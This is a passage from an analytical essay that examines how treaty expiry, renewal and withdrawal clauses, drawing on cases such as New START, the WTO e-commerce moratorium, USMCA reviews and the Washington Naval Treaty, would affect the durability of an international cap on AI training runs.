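States that have long ignored a commitment can also react quickly once it threatens their interests. The Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty under which Latin American states accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over almost any legal dispute between them, was in force for nearly four decades before any state used it to bring a case. Two states have left it. El Salvador withdrew in 1973 to keep a border dispute with Honduras away from the court, and Colombia in 2012 after a judgment in its dispute with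 Nicaragua. The United States likewise withdrew from a 1955 treaty with Iran that Iran had used to sue it several times.

However, leaders can still be biased when they pay careful attention. The politicians in the experiments by Sheffer and colleagues were concentrating on the tasks and still favoured the status quo. ESIL's *Behavioral International Law and Economics* notes that psychological research in international relations has mostly studied senior decision-makers dealing with security, including President Roosevelt during the Munich crisis of 1938. But that research leaves out international rules, so it does not test whether a leader who wants to end a limit will let a renewal date pass.

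An AI cap would get enough attention that Washington would not forget to send a notice, and the paperwork would not deter it. But the attention would also make leaving a stronger signal to rivals and voters that the government wanted to train larger models. Divisions at home would probably deepen too, because more groups would have something to lose. For a critical party firmly opposed to a limit, *f* is probably close to one. It could be much lower for a government that is mildly opposed or divided, and the default would matter most for such a government.

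### Which agreements get which clause

Counting how many treaties of each type survive is an unreliable way to measure the effect of the default, because governments choose the clause. If they put durable clauses in agreements they already expect to keep, those agreements will last longer even if the clause has no effect.

Suppose that out of 100 treaties, fifty are solid, with a 90 percent chance of lasting twenty years, and fifty are shaky, with a 30 percent chance. The ending rule has no effect on how long any of them lasts. Negotiators give unlimited duration to forty of the solid treaties and ten of the shaky ones, and end dates to the rest. After twenty years, 78 percent of the treaties with unlimited duration should still be in force, compared with 42 percent of those with end dates. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 36 percentage points, all of it due to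 which treaties the negotiators chose to give unlimited duration.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* links uncertainty to end dates, which suggests that real negotiators do choose in roughly this way. Some may also know how defaults work. A 2015 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris raised the question of whether negotiators recognize the effect and use it, and suggested services trade as a place to look. Some trade agreements open only the sectors that a country lists, while others open every sector that it does not exclude. If negotiators pick the default for its effect, a durable clause may show only that a limit's supporters were in the stronger position from the start.

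States also choose which treaties to join. The Revised General Act of 1949, which commits its members to settle disputes peacefully, renews automatically every five years unless a party gives notice six months ahead. In 2019 it had eight parties, seven of which had also accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice by a separate declaration. Vermeer and Akande say the treaty has few members largely because it restricts leaving. If the eight stay for decades, the renewal clause may explain little of that, because states that wanted an easy exit never joined.

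The bias may not always favour durable clauses. If contested treaties tend to be sturdier, as Nzelibe argues, and their opponents often get an end date in exchange for agreeing, some of the sturdiest treaties will have end dates, and a simple count will understate how effective durable clauses are.

Experiments avoid these problems by assigning the default at random, which nobody can do with treaties. The closest substitute would be a treaty whose rule for ending changed while its members and subject stayed the same. Without such a case, the histories of individual treaties can help, especially when a critical party wanted a limit to end and the records show what it did.

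## Treaties that expire unless renewed

An expiring limit survives only if somebody starts work on renewing it before the end date.

### From the proposal to the day after

The sample expiry clause for the imaginary AI cap does not say who must propose an extension, so any government may propose one, but none has to. New START was slightly more specific, requiring both sides to consider an extension together if either raised it, though neither had to agree. A critical party can also use the extension decision to demand concessions, including on unrelated subjects.

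After governments agree to extend a treaty, some still need approval at home. When the United States and Russia extended New START in 2021, the Russian parliament had to pass a law, but the US Senate did not vote, because the treaty it approved in 2010 already contained the option to extend. Drafters can include such an option so that supporters of a limit don't have to win a second Senate vote, but it covers only as many extensions as the text allows, which in New START was one.

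If the date passes without an agreement, the Vienna Convention releases the parties from any further duty to perform the treaty. Once the cap expired, inspectors would lose their right of entry and governments could stop exchanging data. Training runs would not necessarily grow immediately, because most governments would have enforced the cap through national laws or licences. Unless these also have an end date, they stay in force until someone repeals them, so a government that wanted larger runs would have to change them first. Restoring the international cap would usually require a new agreement, since there would be no treaty left to extend.

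### New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year on the other's territory. The treaty would end in February 2021 unless the two governments used their option to extend it by up to five years.

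The two governments nearly missed that date. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join the talks, and China refused. In October President Putin offered a one-year extension without conditions. The United States also wanted a freeze on all nuclear warheads, including types that New START did not cover. Russia said it could accept a freeze for a year but not the verification the United States wanted, and the talks stalled. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the deadline, and sought the full five years. Russia agreed, and the two governments completed the extension on 3 February, two days before the deadline. Trump had spent a year holding out for more, so the limits may have lasted another five years only because Biden won the election.

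Inspections under New START had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023, a year after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in the treaty. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. Russia stopped sharing data but said it would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty ended. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty remained legally binding for its last three years, but neither side could check the other's warheads on site.

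In September 2025 Putin also offered to observe the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The two governments had already used their one extension, so prolonging the treaty itself would have required an amendment or a new treaty, but they could make voluntary pledges without either. Trump told reporters that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his administration did not take it up. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's article *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

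New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, in the arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. Lewis and Stein saw little agreement on what a successor might contain.

Much of the public account of the following months comes from Moscow, which has an interest in blaming Washington. In *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state television, Mamrov (2026) writes that in July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, accused the United States of claiming it could act without restriction. Gatilov conceded that Washington was not yet talking about an outright increase in warheads, but said it had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and refit some aircraft to carry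 nuclear weapons. In August Kommersant reported that Washington had refused to hold talks under current conditions and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals.

Negotiations had still not begun at the end of September. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes a Kremlin spokesman who expected the talks to be lengthy once they began. In November the CSTO, a Russian-led military alliance, regretted that nobody had acted on the offer to keep the limits (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, according to another Russian state media report (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026),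 but a statement of that kind sets no numerical limit on anyone's arsenal.

Treaty records seldom show what happens when the default changes but the parties and subject stay the same. New START comes fairly close. For fifteen years its limits continued by default, and either side could end them on three months' notice. Neither did, even in 2023, when Russia was angry enough to stop cooperating with almost everything else in the treaty. On the last day the default changed and the limits ended, although one party was publicly offering to keep them and the other had never given notice to end them.

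The comparison is flawed because an end date also reduces the need to withdraw. Trump's first administration gave notice to leave two other arms control treaties that included Russia, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, neither of which had an end date. A government that disliked New START could just wait for it to expire, but might have given notice if it hadn't had that option. Still, a president who calls an offer a good idea and then does nothing about it looks more like a mild or distracted opponent than a firm one, and a default should have the most influence on governments whose opposition is mild or distracted.

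### Limits that outlived the treaty

Putin's offer had a precedent. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. It had a five-year term, the same length that one proposal recommends for an AI agreement. When it was due to expire on 3 October 1977, the two sides had not finished negotiating its successor.

In late September the United States declared that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet Union issued a matching statement. These statements were not treaties, so they did not need ratification. The two countries signed the successor agreement, SALT II, in 1979. The United States never ratified it, but both governments continued to observe the main SALT limits as a matter of policy. In May 1986, almost fourteen years after the original five-year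 agreement took effect, President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits, citing Soviet violations.

The START I treaty expired in December 2009. The United States and Russia said they would continue to work together in its spirit, but inspections stopped until New START replaced it fourteen months later.

In both 1977 and 2009, negotiators were working on a replacement and expected to finish it. Exceeding the old limits would have endangered a deal that both governments wanted. In 2026 there were no such talks, so neither government had a pending deal to protect by keeping to the old limits. Promises about SALT I were also easier to trust, because satellites could count missile silos and submarines. Satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, and they would have trouble telling a permitted training run from a forbidden one in the same data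 centre. An AI cap that lapsed during serious talks on a better one might survive informally for a while, if governments had ways besides satellites to check on each other.

Informal limits also shift the burden of acting back to whoever wants to end them. After October 1977 the SALT limits had no end date, and they continued until a president publicly abandoned them more than eight years later.

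### Renewing the same limit for decades

In May 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) declared that they would continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films. Members had to renew this temporary moratorium at their ministerial conferences, which normally take place every two years. They decide by consensus, so one objector can block a renewal.

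Under the survival model, this arrangement should have collapsed quickly. Members renewed the moratorium about ten times between 1998 and 2024, and the organization had around 160 members for much of that period. If members decided independently, each would need about a 99.96 percent chance of consenting every time for ten renewals in a row to have even a 50 percent chance. Yet several members openly doubted the moratorium, including India, South Africa and Indonesia, which argued that it cost developing countries revenue as trade moved online.

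Their decisions were plainly not independent. A government that blocks a consensus does so alone and in front of everyone else, much like one that withdraws. Members also tended to renew the moratorium together with a second one, which barred one type of complaint about intellectual property. Many developing countries wanted to keep the second, while the United States and others wanted to keep the first, so each group had something to lose if the renewals failed. Each vote was formally a new decision, but after a few rounds an objector was in effect proposing to disturb an established arrangement. Repeated renewal can therefore make a limit nearly permanent, because political pressure puts most of the burden on its opponents even though its supporters must still act to renew it.

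The moratorium also lasted longer because members usually renewed it until their next conference rather than until a fixed date. In 2019 they renewed it until a conference planned for June 2020. The pandemic delayed that conference by two years, so the moratorium continued for two extra years without another decision on its merits.

Critics of the moratorium then obtained firmer wording, under which it could expire even if no conference took place. The 2022 renewal added a fallback calendar date. The 2024 renewal stated that the moratorium would expire at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

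A lapse in the WTO moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions would matter less than the lapse of New START did. The 1999 ministerial conference in Seattle collapsed without renewing the moratorium, but governments still didn't charge the duties before renewing it two years later in Doha. Most weren't ready to charge them anyway, since few had a system for taxing a download at the border. An AI cap would be much harder to sustain through a lapse, because it would hold back companies that already had the chips and plans for a larger training run.

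### Washington and Beijing at the deadline

Two agreements between the states that matter most for AI show how a renewal date gives governments leverage. The older is the science and technology agreement that the United States and China signed in January 1979, just after establishing diplomatic relations. It set terms for joint research between their government agencies, and for decades the two governments renewed it about every five years with little public argument.

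By August 2023, when the US-China science and technology agreement was next due to expire, many in Congress thought that it helped China acquire American technology. The Biden administration agreed to two successive six-month extensions so that it could negotiate changes, but the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024. In December the two governments signed a protocol that extended it for five years from that date. The protocol limited the agreement to basic research between government agencies and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The United States also obtained new terms on researcher safety and data sharing.

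The United States could demand this because doing nothing would have ended the agreement. The lapse was fairly harmless, since the parties could cover the missing months by backdating the renewal. Backdating could not fix a lapse in an AI cap, because the training runs would already have happened.

The trade truce between the United States and China is a harsher example. In the spring of 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. They suspended most of the increases for 90 days in May and for another 90 in August. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, the two governments set a new end date of 10 November 2026. The truce is not a treaty. Each government has suspended its own measures until a set date, and they return if it does nothing. The Conversation's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that a lapse would automatically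 restore Chinese export controls and could halt production of goods from smartphones to fighter jets.

On 23 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a two-month extension of the US-China trade truce, to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bessent had hoped to explore a bigger deal and that he complained that China was buying enough soybeans but too little other American farm produce.

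The two sides still disagreed after the announcement. On 6 November, four days before the old deadline, American officials pressed China to honour its Busan commitments immediately. China had said the day before that it would buy more farm goods only if both sides carried out a proposed $60 billion package of tariff cuts (Reuters, *US urged Beijing to implement commitments of Busan trade deal, Treasury says*, 2026). China put the extension into effect on 9 November, with one day left. It covered a 24 percent tariff, special port fees, export controls on certain minerals, and restrictions on more than two dozen American firms (Reuters, *China extends US trade truce by two months*, 2026). Washington extended some of its own suspensions at about the same time, according to a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*,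 2026).

Trump and Xi met again later that month in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports that the talks brought no change in tariffs and no agreement to extend the pact past 10 January. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, then tied any further extension to faster and larger Chinese shipments of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. He said the governments had settled on only two months because of concerns about compliance, and that a longer period would be possible if Washington saw progress, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026).

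So governments can also bargain over the length of an extension. A short one keeps the threat of a lapse close, but it also creates more chances for an accidental lapse. If every renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others, a truce that needed renewing every two months would have only a 53 percent chance of lasting a year. The real chance is probably higher, because both governments know a lapse would hurt them, and that gives even an unenthusiastic government a reason to renew. Nothing visible happened the day after New START expired, but if the truce lapsed, factories could soon run short of parts.

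An AI cap could easily become part of the same bargain. ChinaTechNews.com reported that Bessent's September talks also covered a formal dialogue on AI, with a channel for communicating about serious incidents. By late November, new American restrictions on AI chips were straining the truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Negotiators can keep some subjects separate. Reuters' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026) notes that the September talks did not cover the small number of advanced American chips that need an export licence. But at the next deadline, either government could demand trade concessions, such as rare earths, in exchange for signing an AI cap.

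### A long term with early reviews

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has an end date but is designed to avoid a last-minute crisis over renewal. On 1 July 2020 it replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which had no end date. During the negotiations, the Trump administration reportedly wanted the new agreement to expire after five years unless all three countries chose to continue it (*The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal*, 2018). Canada and Mexico objected that companies could not plan investments on that basis. They disliked even the softer clause in the final agreement, but accepted it to get the rest, according to Brookings' *USMCA review upcoming elections and a path forward*.

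Sixteen years is a long term, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first one was 25. Article 34.7, in the agreement's closing chapter, *Final Provisions* (2023), sets out how the renewal works:

1. The agreement ends after sixteen years, on 1 July 2036, unless all three countries extend it.
2. They hold a joint review after six years, at which each head of government confirms in writing whether the country wants another sixteen-year term.
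3. If all three confirm, the extension is automatic, and they review the agreement again within six years.
4. If any of them does not, they hold a review every year for the rest of the term, and they can still extend the agreement at any point by confirming in writing.

A country can also withdraw on six months' notice, in which case the agreement continues between the other two.

At the first review, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the agreement. The United States declined, but the agreement did not lapse. Greer said it remained in force while the United States sought to address the agreement's shortcomings and the American trade deficits with both neighbours, according to Xinhua's *U.S. leaves USMCA renewal on hold, remains open to Mexico, Canada talks* (2026). A third round of talks with Mexico was due later in July. The law firm White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*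 (2026) notes that Canada had not yet begun substantive negotiations on the text.

Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) calls the review a procedural success because the governments met on time and the US administration consulted Congress as the law required. But the discussion strayed from the agreement to migration, organized crime, fentanyl and American tariffs under a separate law. These topics crowded out updates on subjects such as digital trade and AI. Brookings blames how governments used the review rather than its design, and recommends that future reviews stick to the agreement. That seems optimistic, because nothing in the clause stops a government from raising whatever it cares about most.

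How much protection early reviews give depends on why a renewal fails. With the survival model's original inputs (80 and 90 percent), three parties that face a single deadline all renew 37 percent of the time. If they instead have ten chances, one a year starting in the sixth year, the probability that they extend the agreement at least once is 99 percent if they form new opinions every year, but only 51 percent if their opinions never change. Repeated reviews can make up for inattention, but not for a party's firm opposition.

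The reviews may also make refusal more tempting. In July 2026 the United States could decline to renew the agreement, keep all its benefits for up to ten more years, and ask for concessions again the following summer. Declining would have ended the agreement under the five-year clause the United States first proposed.

A long lead time before an AI cap expired would let governments negotiate a successor before any company could lawfully exceed the limit. More time would have helped in 2021, when New START's supporters had sixteen days before the treaty expired. It would have helped less in 2026, when the end date had been public for five years and only one side wanted to keep the limits on the terms available. A party can also cut the lead time short by withdrawing, which the USMCA allows on six months' notice.

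## Treaties that renew themselves unless a party objects

Supporters of an expiring limit have to win an extension before every end date. If the limit renews itself, they don't have to do anything, and it ends only if a party objects in time. How easily a party can block renewal depends on the details of the clause.

### When a party may object, and for whom

Most of the world's self-renewing agreements are probably bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. *International Investment Policymaking in Transition*, a June 2013 note from the United Nations trade and development body (UNCTAD), describes how these treaties end. Most have a first term of ten or fifteen years. After that, about 80 percent continue indefinitely, and either government can end them at any time by giving notice. Most of the rest renew for further fixed terms, and a government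 that wants to leave must give notice before the current term ends, usually six or twelve months ahead.

The fixed terms vary widely. A treaty between Bangladesh and Switzerland renews every two years, and one between Cambodia and Croatia every fifteen. If Cambodia misses the notice date in June 2031, it cannot leave on its own before June 2047. A government that holds office for four years has about a one in four chance of being in power on a notice date that comes once every fifteen years. It could send notice years early, but a successor would then have time to withdraw it.

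Long fixed terms protect a treaty from brief spells of hostility. But a deadline for giving notice also gives officials a reason to reconsider the treaty, whereas a government that can leave at any time may never consider whether it should.

In a treaty with many parties, it matters a lot whether an objection ends the treaty for everyone or only for the objector. Suppose each of the forty states in the imaginary AI cap has an independent 1 percent chance of objecting at a renewal date. If one objection ends the cap for all, the cap has a 67 percent chance of surviving that date. If an objection frees only the objector, there is a 98 percent chance that the United States and China both remain bound. An objection from either of those two would defeat the purpose of the cap under both rules, but the first rule also lets any of the other thirty-eight states release them.

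Some obligations continue after a treaty ends. Most investment treaties have a survival clause, which typically protects existing investments for another ten or fifteen years. GSOMIA, an intelligence pact between Japan and South Korea, requires each country to keep protecting the other's secrets even if the pact ends ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic*, 2016).

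| Agreement | First term | After that | One notice ends it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936 | Until two years after any notice | Everyone |
| Montreux Convention (1936) | 20 years | Until two years after any notice | Everyone |
| Genocide Convention (1948) | 10 years | Five-year periods | The sender |
| Japan–South Korea intelligence pact (2016) | 1 year | One-year periods | Both |
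| Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement (2018) | 16 years | Five-year periods | Everyone, if it is an objection to renewal |
| Black Sea Grain Initiative (2022) | 120 days | 120-day periods | Everyone |

### Two treaties that nobody ended

States seldom leave multilateral treaties of any kind. Helfer counted 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded between 1945 and 2004. At least one party had left 191 of them, or 3.5 percent. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14 percent for those from the first five years after the Second World War. So the survival of one self-renewing treaty is weak evidence of its renewal clause's effect.

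The Genocide Convention entered into force in January 1951, and its first term ended ten years later. By January 2021 it had renewed thirteen times, and no party had given notice of denunciation. The Gambia had sued Myanmar under the Convention in November 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya minority. Myanmar then had until July 2020 to give notice before the next renewal, but it did not.

States probably stay in the Genocide Convention mainly because leaving would damage their reputation and gain them little, rather than through inertia. A government that left would appear to be planning a genocide or admitting to one. Customary international law would still forbid it from committing genocide, and giving notice of withdrawal would not stop a case that another state had already filed against it.

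The Montreux Convention is a better comparison for a limit on AI, because it restricts military power and some of its parties have been rivals. It governs the Turkish straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. States without a Black Sea coast may keep only a limited tonnage of warships in that sea, for no more than 21 days at a time. The Convention's twenty-year term ended in November 1956, and since then any party has been able to end it for all parties by giving two years' notice. None had done so by February 2022, when Turkey used the Convention to close the straits to Russian and Ukrainian warships.

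One critical party, the Soviet Union, had seriously wanted different terms. In 1945 and 1946 it pressed Turkey for a share in defending the straits, but Turkey refused with American and British support. The Soviet Union dropped the demand in 1953 and did not give notice to end the treaty in 1954, when it first had the chance.

The Convention's ending clause discouraged parties from giving notice to end it. Once a party denounces the Convention, all the parties have to hold a conference to negotiate a replacement, and the principle of free passage continues indefinitely. An unhappy party therefore had to weigh the Convention against whatever a conference might produce, and the Soviet Union might have lost the limits that kept large American fleets away from its southern coast. Drafters of a limit on AI could copy this feature if the critical parties feared a new negotiation more than they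 disliked the old terms.

### What happened to investment treaties

UNCTAD estimated that by the end of 2013, 1,325 investment treaties had passed their first term and remained in force, with each party free to leave at any time. It expected the total to reach 1,598 by the end of 2018. For both figures, it examined the available treaty texts and used a representative sample of more than 300 to extrapolate to the rest.

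Exits have been much less common. UNCTAD's *The reform of international investment agreements* (2025) reports at least 592 terminated agreements by the end of 2024, out of 3,323 ever concluded, including broader economic agreements with investment provisions. A year later, at least 600 had been terminated and at least 2,661 were still in force, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026).

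Only some of these 592 agreements ended because one government objected. Often a new agreement replaced the old one. Among those that ended without a replacement, the parties jointly terminated 52 percent, one party denounced 43 percent, and 4 percent expired. Even if one party had denounced 43 percent of all 592, that would be about 255 agreements, or less than 8 percent of all agreements concluded.

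The totals don't show whether governments kept the other treaties because they liked them or because they had stopped thinking about them. India's experience suggests that neglect played a large part. The first term of its treaty with the United Kingdom ended in 2005, so India could have left any time after that on a year's notice. In 2011 it lost its first known arbitration under an investment treaty, and claims from other foreign companies followed. In March 2016 it sent termination notices to 58 countries. About 25 other treaties were still in their first terms, so India could only propose joint statements on how to interpret them.

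Indonesia also acted after a large claim, brought in 2012 by Churchill Mining, a British company with a coal project on Borneo, for more than a billion dollars. In March 2014 the Dutch embassy in Jakarta announced that Indonesia would end its treaty with the Netherlands the following year and intended to end all 67 of its investment treaties. Indonesia gave notice as the treaties' notice dates arrived, and ended at least twenty over the next few years.

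The clauses did not change after these claims, but finance and trade ministries began to care about them. They then needed only to send each partner a letter to stop a renewal. Fixed windows for giving notice could also force governments to decide. In September 2012 South Africa gave Belgium and Luxembourg notice that it would not renew a treaty due to expire the following March. UNCTAD reports that most of South Africa's other European treaties were nearing similar dates, and that they would have been extended for ten years or more if no one had objected.

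A government that withdraws from a treaty on its own can remain bound by its obligations for up to 25 years under a survival clause. When both governments agree to end a treaty, they can cancel the survival clause too, and UNCTAD found that they did so in 94 percent of joint terminations. In practice, then, survival clauses mostly constrain a state that leaves without its partner's consent. A survival clause in a treaty limiting AI could bind a departing state for years, if that state was willing to obey it.

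### Japan and the naval limits

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan could have three tons of battleship for every five that the Americans or the British had. Under Article XXIII, the treaty would stay in force until 31 December 1936. If no party had given notice to end it two years before that date, it would continue until two years after one did (text from San Diego State University's website).

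The United States received Japan's notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Cordell Hull pointed out the same day, in the U.S. Department of State's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934* (1934), that the treaty's provisions remained in force until the end of 1936. Some accounts wrongly give the impression that it ended in 1934. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which supplemented it, was also due to lapse at the end of 1936, as Time reported.

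Japan would have lost little by missing the deadline, since a notice three months late would still have ended the treaty in March 1937. If the treaty had instead renewed for a fixed term of ten years, Japan would have had to obey it until 1946 or break it. Its government had already walked out of the League of Nations and might well have broken the treaty too.

Time wrote that the whole world had long expected Japan's notice to end the treaty. Japan wanted the right to a fleet as large as the American or British one. Hull rejected this, arguing that nations with different defensive needs should have equal security rather than equal armaments.

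The treaty required all five powers to meet within a year of any notice. They met in London in December 1935, and Japan left in January when the others still refused parity. The two years' notice led to negotiations, but no available compromise satisfied Japan. Japan's notice ended the limits for all five powers, and on 1 January 1937, the first day without them, British shipyards laid the keels of two new battleships.

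### Notice as a bargaining move

Some governments object because threatening to end a treaty gives them leverage. The Black Sea Grain Initiative of July 2022 let Ukraine export grain from three ports that Russia had blockaded. According to Agri-Pulse, it renewed every 120 days unless Russia, Ukraine or Turkey objected or demanded a change, and any change needed the agreement of all three.

The deal renewed automatically once, in November 2022. After Ukraine struck a naval base in Sevastopol, Russia suspended its participation on 30 October and warned that it could not guarantee the safety of commercial ships. It returned within three days and let the deal renew, according to Cyprus Shipping News (2023). Russia's foreign ministry called the renewal a "technical extension" without changes, The Moscow Times (2022) reported.

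In March 2023 Russia offered to extend the Black Sea Grain Initiative by only 60 days. A UN spokesman told Nichols, a Reuters reporter, that the text clearly called for 120, but he also said that, in the circumstances, the Secretary-General was concentrating on keeping the deal going (United Nations' *Note to Correspondents*). The parties extended it on the day it was due to expire (UN News' *Black Sea Grain Initiative extended on deadline day*), but the UN announcement did not say for how long. In May they agreed on another 60 days. Russia ended the deal on 17 July, less than a year after it began, after repeatedly demanding the removal of obstacles to its own food and fertilizer exports, as Just Food reported.

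Under its text, the grain deal would have renewed each time unless a party objected. After March 2023, though, it lasted only as long as Russia actively agreed to it, much like an agreement with an end date. The short terms gave Russia four chances to make demands in the first year. Legal renewal alone also could not keep ships sailing, because they would not sail if Russia might attack them.

South Korea used the same kind of leverage against Japan, but the agreement survived. Their intelligence pact renews every year unless one of them gives 90 days' notice. In August 2019, Seoul seemed ready to let it renew until Japan dropped South Korea from a list of preferred trading partners. Connecticut Public (2019) reported that Seoul announced its decision to end the pact just two days before the notice deadline. If the deadline had fallen in the spring, South Korea could not easily have used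 the pact as leverage when the trade dispute peaked.

Giving notice reverses the default, so once South Korea had done so, the pact would end in November unless somebody acted. The United States put heavy public pressure on its ally. Seoul suspended its notice six hours before the pact was to expire, after Tokyo agreed to reopen trade talks (Associated Press (2019)). Most South Korean analysts had expected the pact to lapse because they saw no way for the government to renew it without losing face.

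The pact has no provision for suspending a notice. South Korea maintained that it could still end the pact at any time, and its Ministry of National Defense repeated this in the *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020). The August 2020 notice deadline passed without progress, according to Lim's *Drifting GSOMIA, South Korea "Ready to Terminate Anytime"*. South Korea withdrew the notice and its suspension only in March 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Complete Normalization of 'Korea-Japan GSOMIA'... All Public Notices from Moon Era Withdrawn*. For more than three years, the pact continued without the protection that its 90-day notice period was supposed to give.

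The short term may itself have been a sign of weak support. South Korea's pact with Japan runs for one year, while its other pacts of this kind run for five years or have no set term, according to Yang in *Korea-Japan Summit... Tense Anticipation Over GSOMIA Normalization*. Governments that distrust each other may choose frequent chances to leave, which then become focal points for their disputes.

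In an earlier case that Helfer describes, the United States gave notice that it was denouncing the Warsaw Convention on air travel to change the rules on airlines' liability, then withdrew the notice before it took effect because it had got what it wanted. His count of exits leaves out such cases, so it understates how often governments use exit clauses as threats.

### When inertia stopped mattering

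In each of these disputes, a government wanted something it thought it could get by sending a notice, which was easy to do. India and Indonesia wanted fewer lawsuits, Japan wanted naval parity, Russia wanted easier exports, and South Korea wanted its trading status back. Automatic renewal could not stop any of them once they had decided to act. This fits the earlier evidence that *f*, the chance that an unhappy government acts, is close to one for a firm opponent.

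Inertia seems to have helped investment treaties survive mainly in the years when few ministers thought about them. A cap on AI training would get more attention from the start, so their long record of renewal is a poor guide to how long a cap would last. The Montreux Convention is more encouraging for supporters of a cap, because its parties kept it even though they knew exactly what it did. But they also had reason to fear what would replace it.

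A notice period helped when the dispute was about something other than the treaty's own terms. South Korea's complaint concerned trade, so Japan could offer trade talks without changing the pact. Two years' notice was not enough to save the naval limits, because Japan objected to the limits themselves. If China gave notice of leaving an AI cap because of tariffs, the other parties might be able to win back its support with trade concessions, but they would have much less to offer if it wanted to train larger models.

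### A fishing ban before there was any fishing

Commercial fleets have never fished the high seas around the North Pole, because ice used to cover them all year. The ice is now retreating. In October 2018 the five states with coasts on the central Arctic Ocean, along with China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union, signed an agreement to keep unregulated fishing from starting there (Vylegzhanin, Young and Berkman, *The Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement as an element in the evolving*). Canada's fisheries minister called it the first agreement of its size that states had reached before any commercial fishing took place in an area (Sevunts, *Arctic nations and fishing powers sign 'historic' agreement on fishery*).

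Fisheries and Oceans Canada publishes the full text of the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*. Parties may let their ships fish commercially in the area only under rules from a regional fisheries organization or interim rules that the parties adopt. The parties also run a joint research programme to find out whether the area has, or will have, stocks that fleets could harvest sustainably.

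The parties meet at least every two years to review the evidence and decide, based on it, whether to begin negotiating a fisheries organization. This review is a weak form of *relaxation condition*, a stated test that must be met before a limit is loosened. The parties have to consider whether the fish could support a sustainable fishery, but they don't have to open one even if the answer is yes. They decide substantive questions by consensus, so a single formal objection can keep the ban in place.

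The *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* could not take effect until all ten signatories had ratified it. It entered into force on 25 June 2021 (Government of Canada, 2018), so its initial sixteen-year term ends in June 2037. After that, it continues for five years at a time unless any party formally objects.

In 2030, Norway alone could stop the others from opening a fishery, but at the renewal date in 2037, any party that wants to fish could end the ban for all ten. This gives both sides a reason to settle earlier. A party that has blocked a well-supported fishery for years would have to expect a frustrated neighbour to object in 2037, so it might prefer to negotiate catch limits first.

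The renewal looks fragile because any of the ten parties can block it by objecting. If each party independently has a 95 percent chance of favouring renewal, and a party that opposes it objects 90 percent of the time, the agreement has a 63 percent chance of surviving one renewal date. With the 80 percent support used in the original survival model, that chance falls to 14 percent. These estimates are probably too low, because all ten parties will see the same scientific evidence and are likely to reach similar views.

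The ban also costs companies no income, since the agreement's preamble states that commercial fishing is unlikely to become viable there in the near future. Inertia has a good chance of preserving a limit like that. But the research that the agreement requires could change that, since a report of large, catchable stocks would give fishing companies a reason to lobby against the ban. An AI cap set well above the largest existing training run would start out in a similar position, but companies might reach it within a year or two rather than decades.

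A party that wants to fish before 2037 can also withdraw at any time on six months' notice. The other parties would remain bound, and they must take lawful measures to deter ships from outside the agreement that undermine it. The withdrawing state would therefore fish without competition from the other parties but might face their countermeasures. If it instead waited and objected to the renewal, it would face no such measures under the agreement, but the other parties could fish too.

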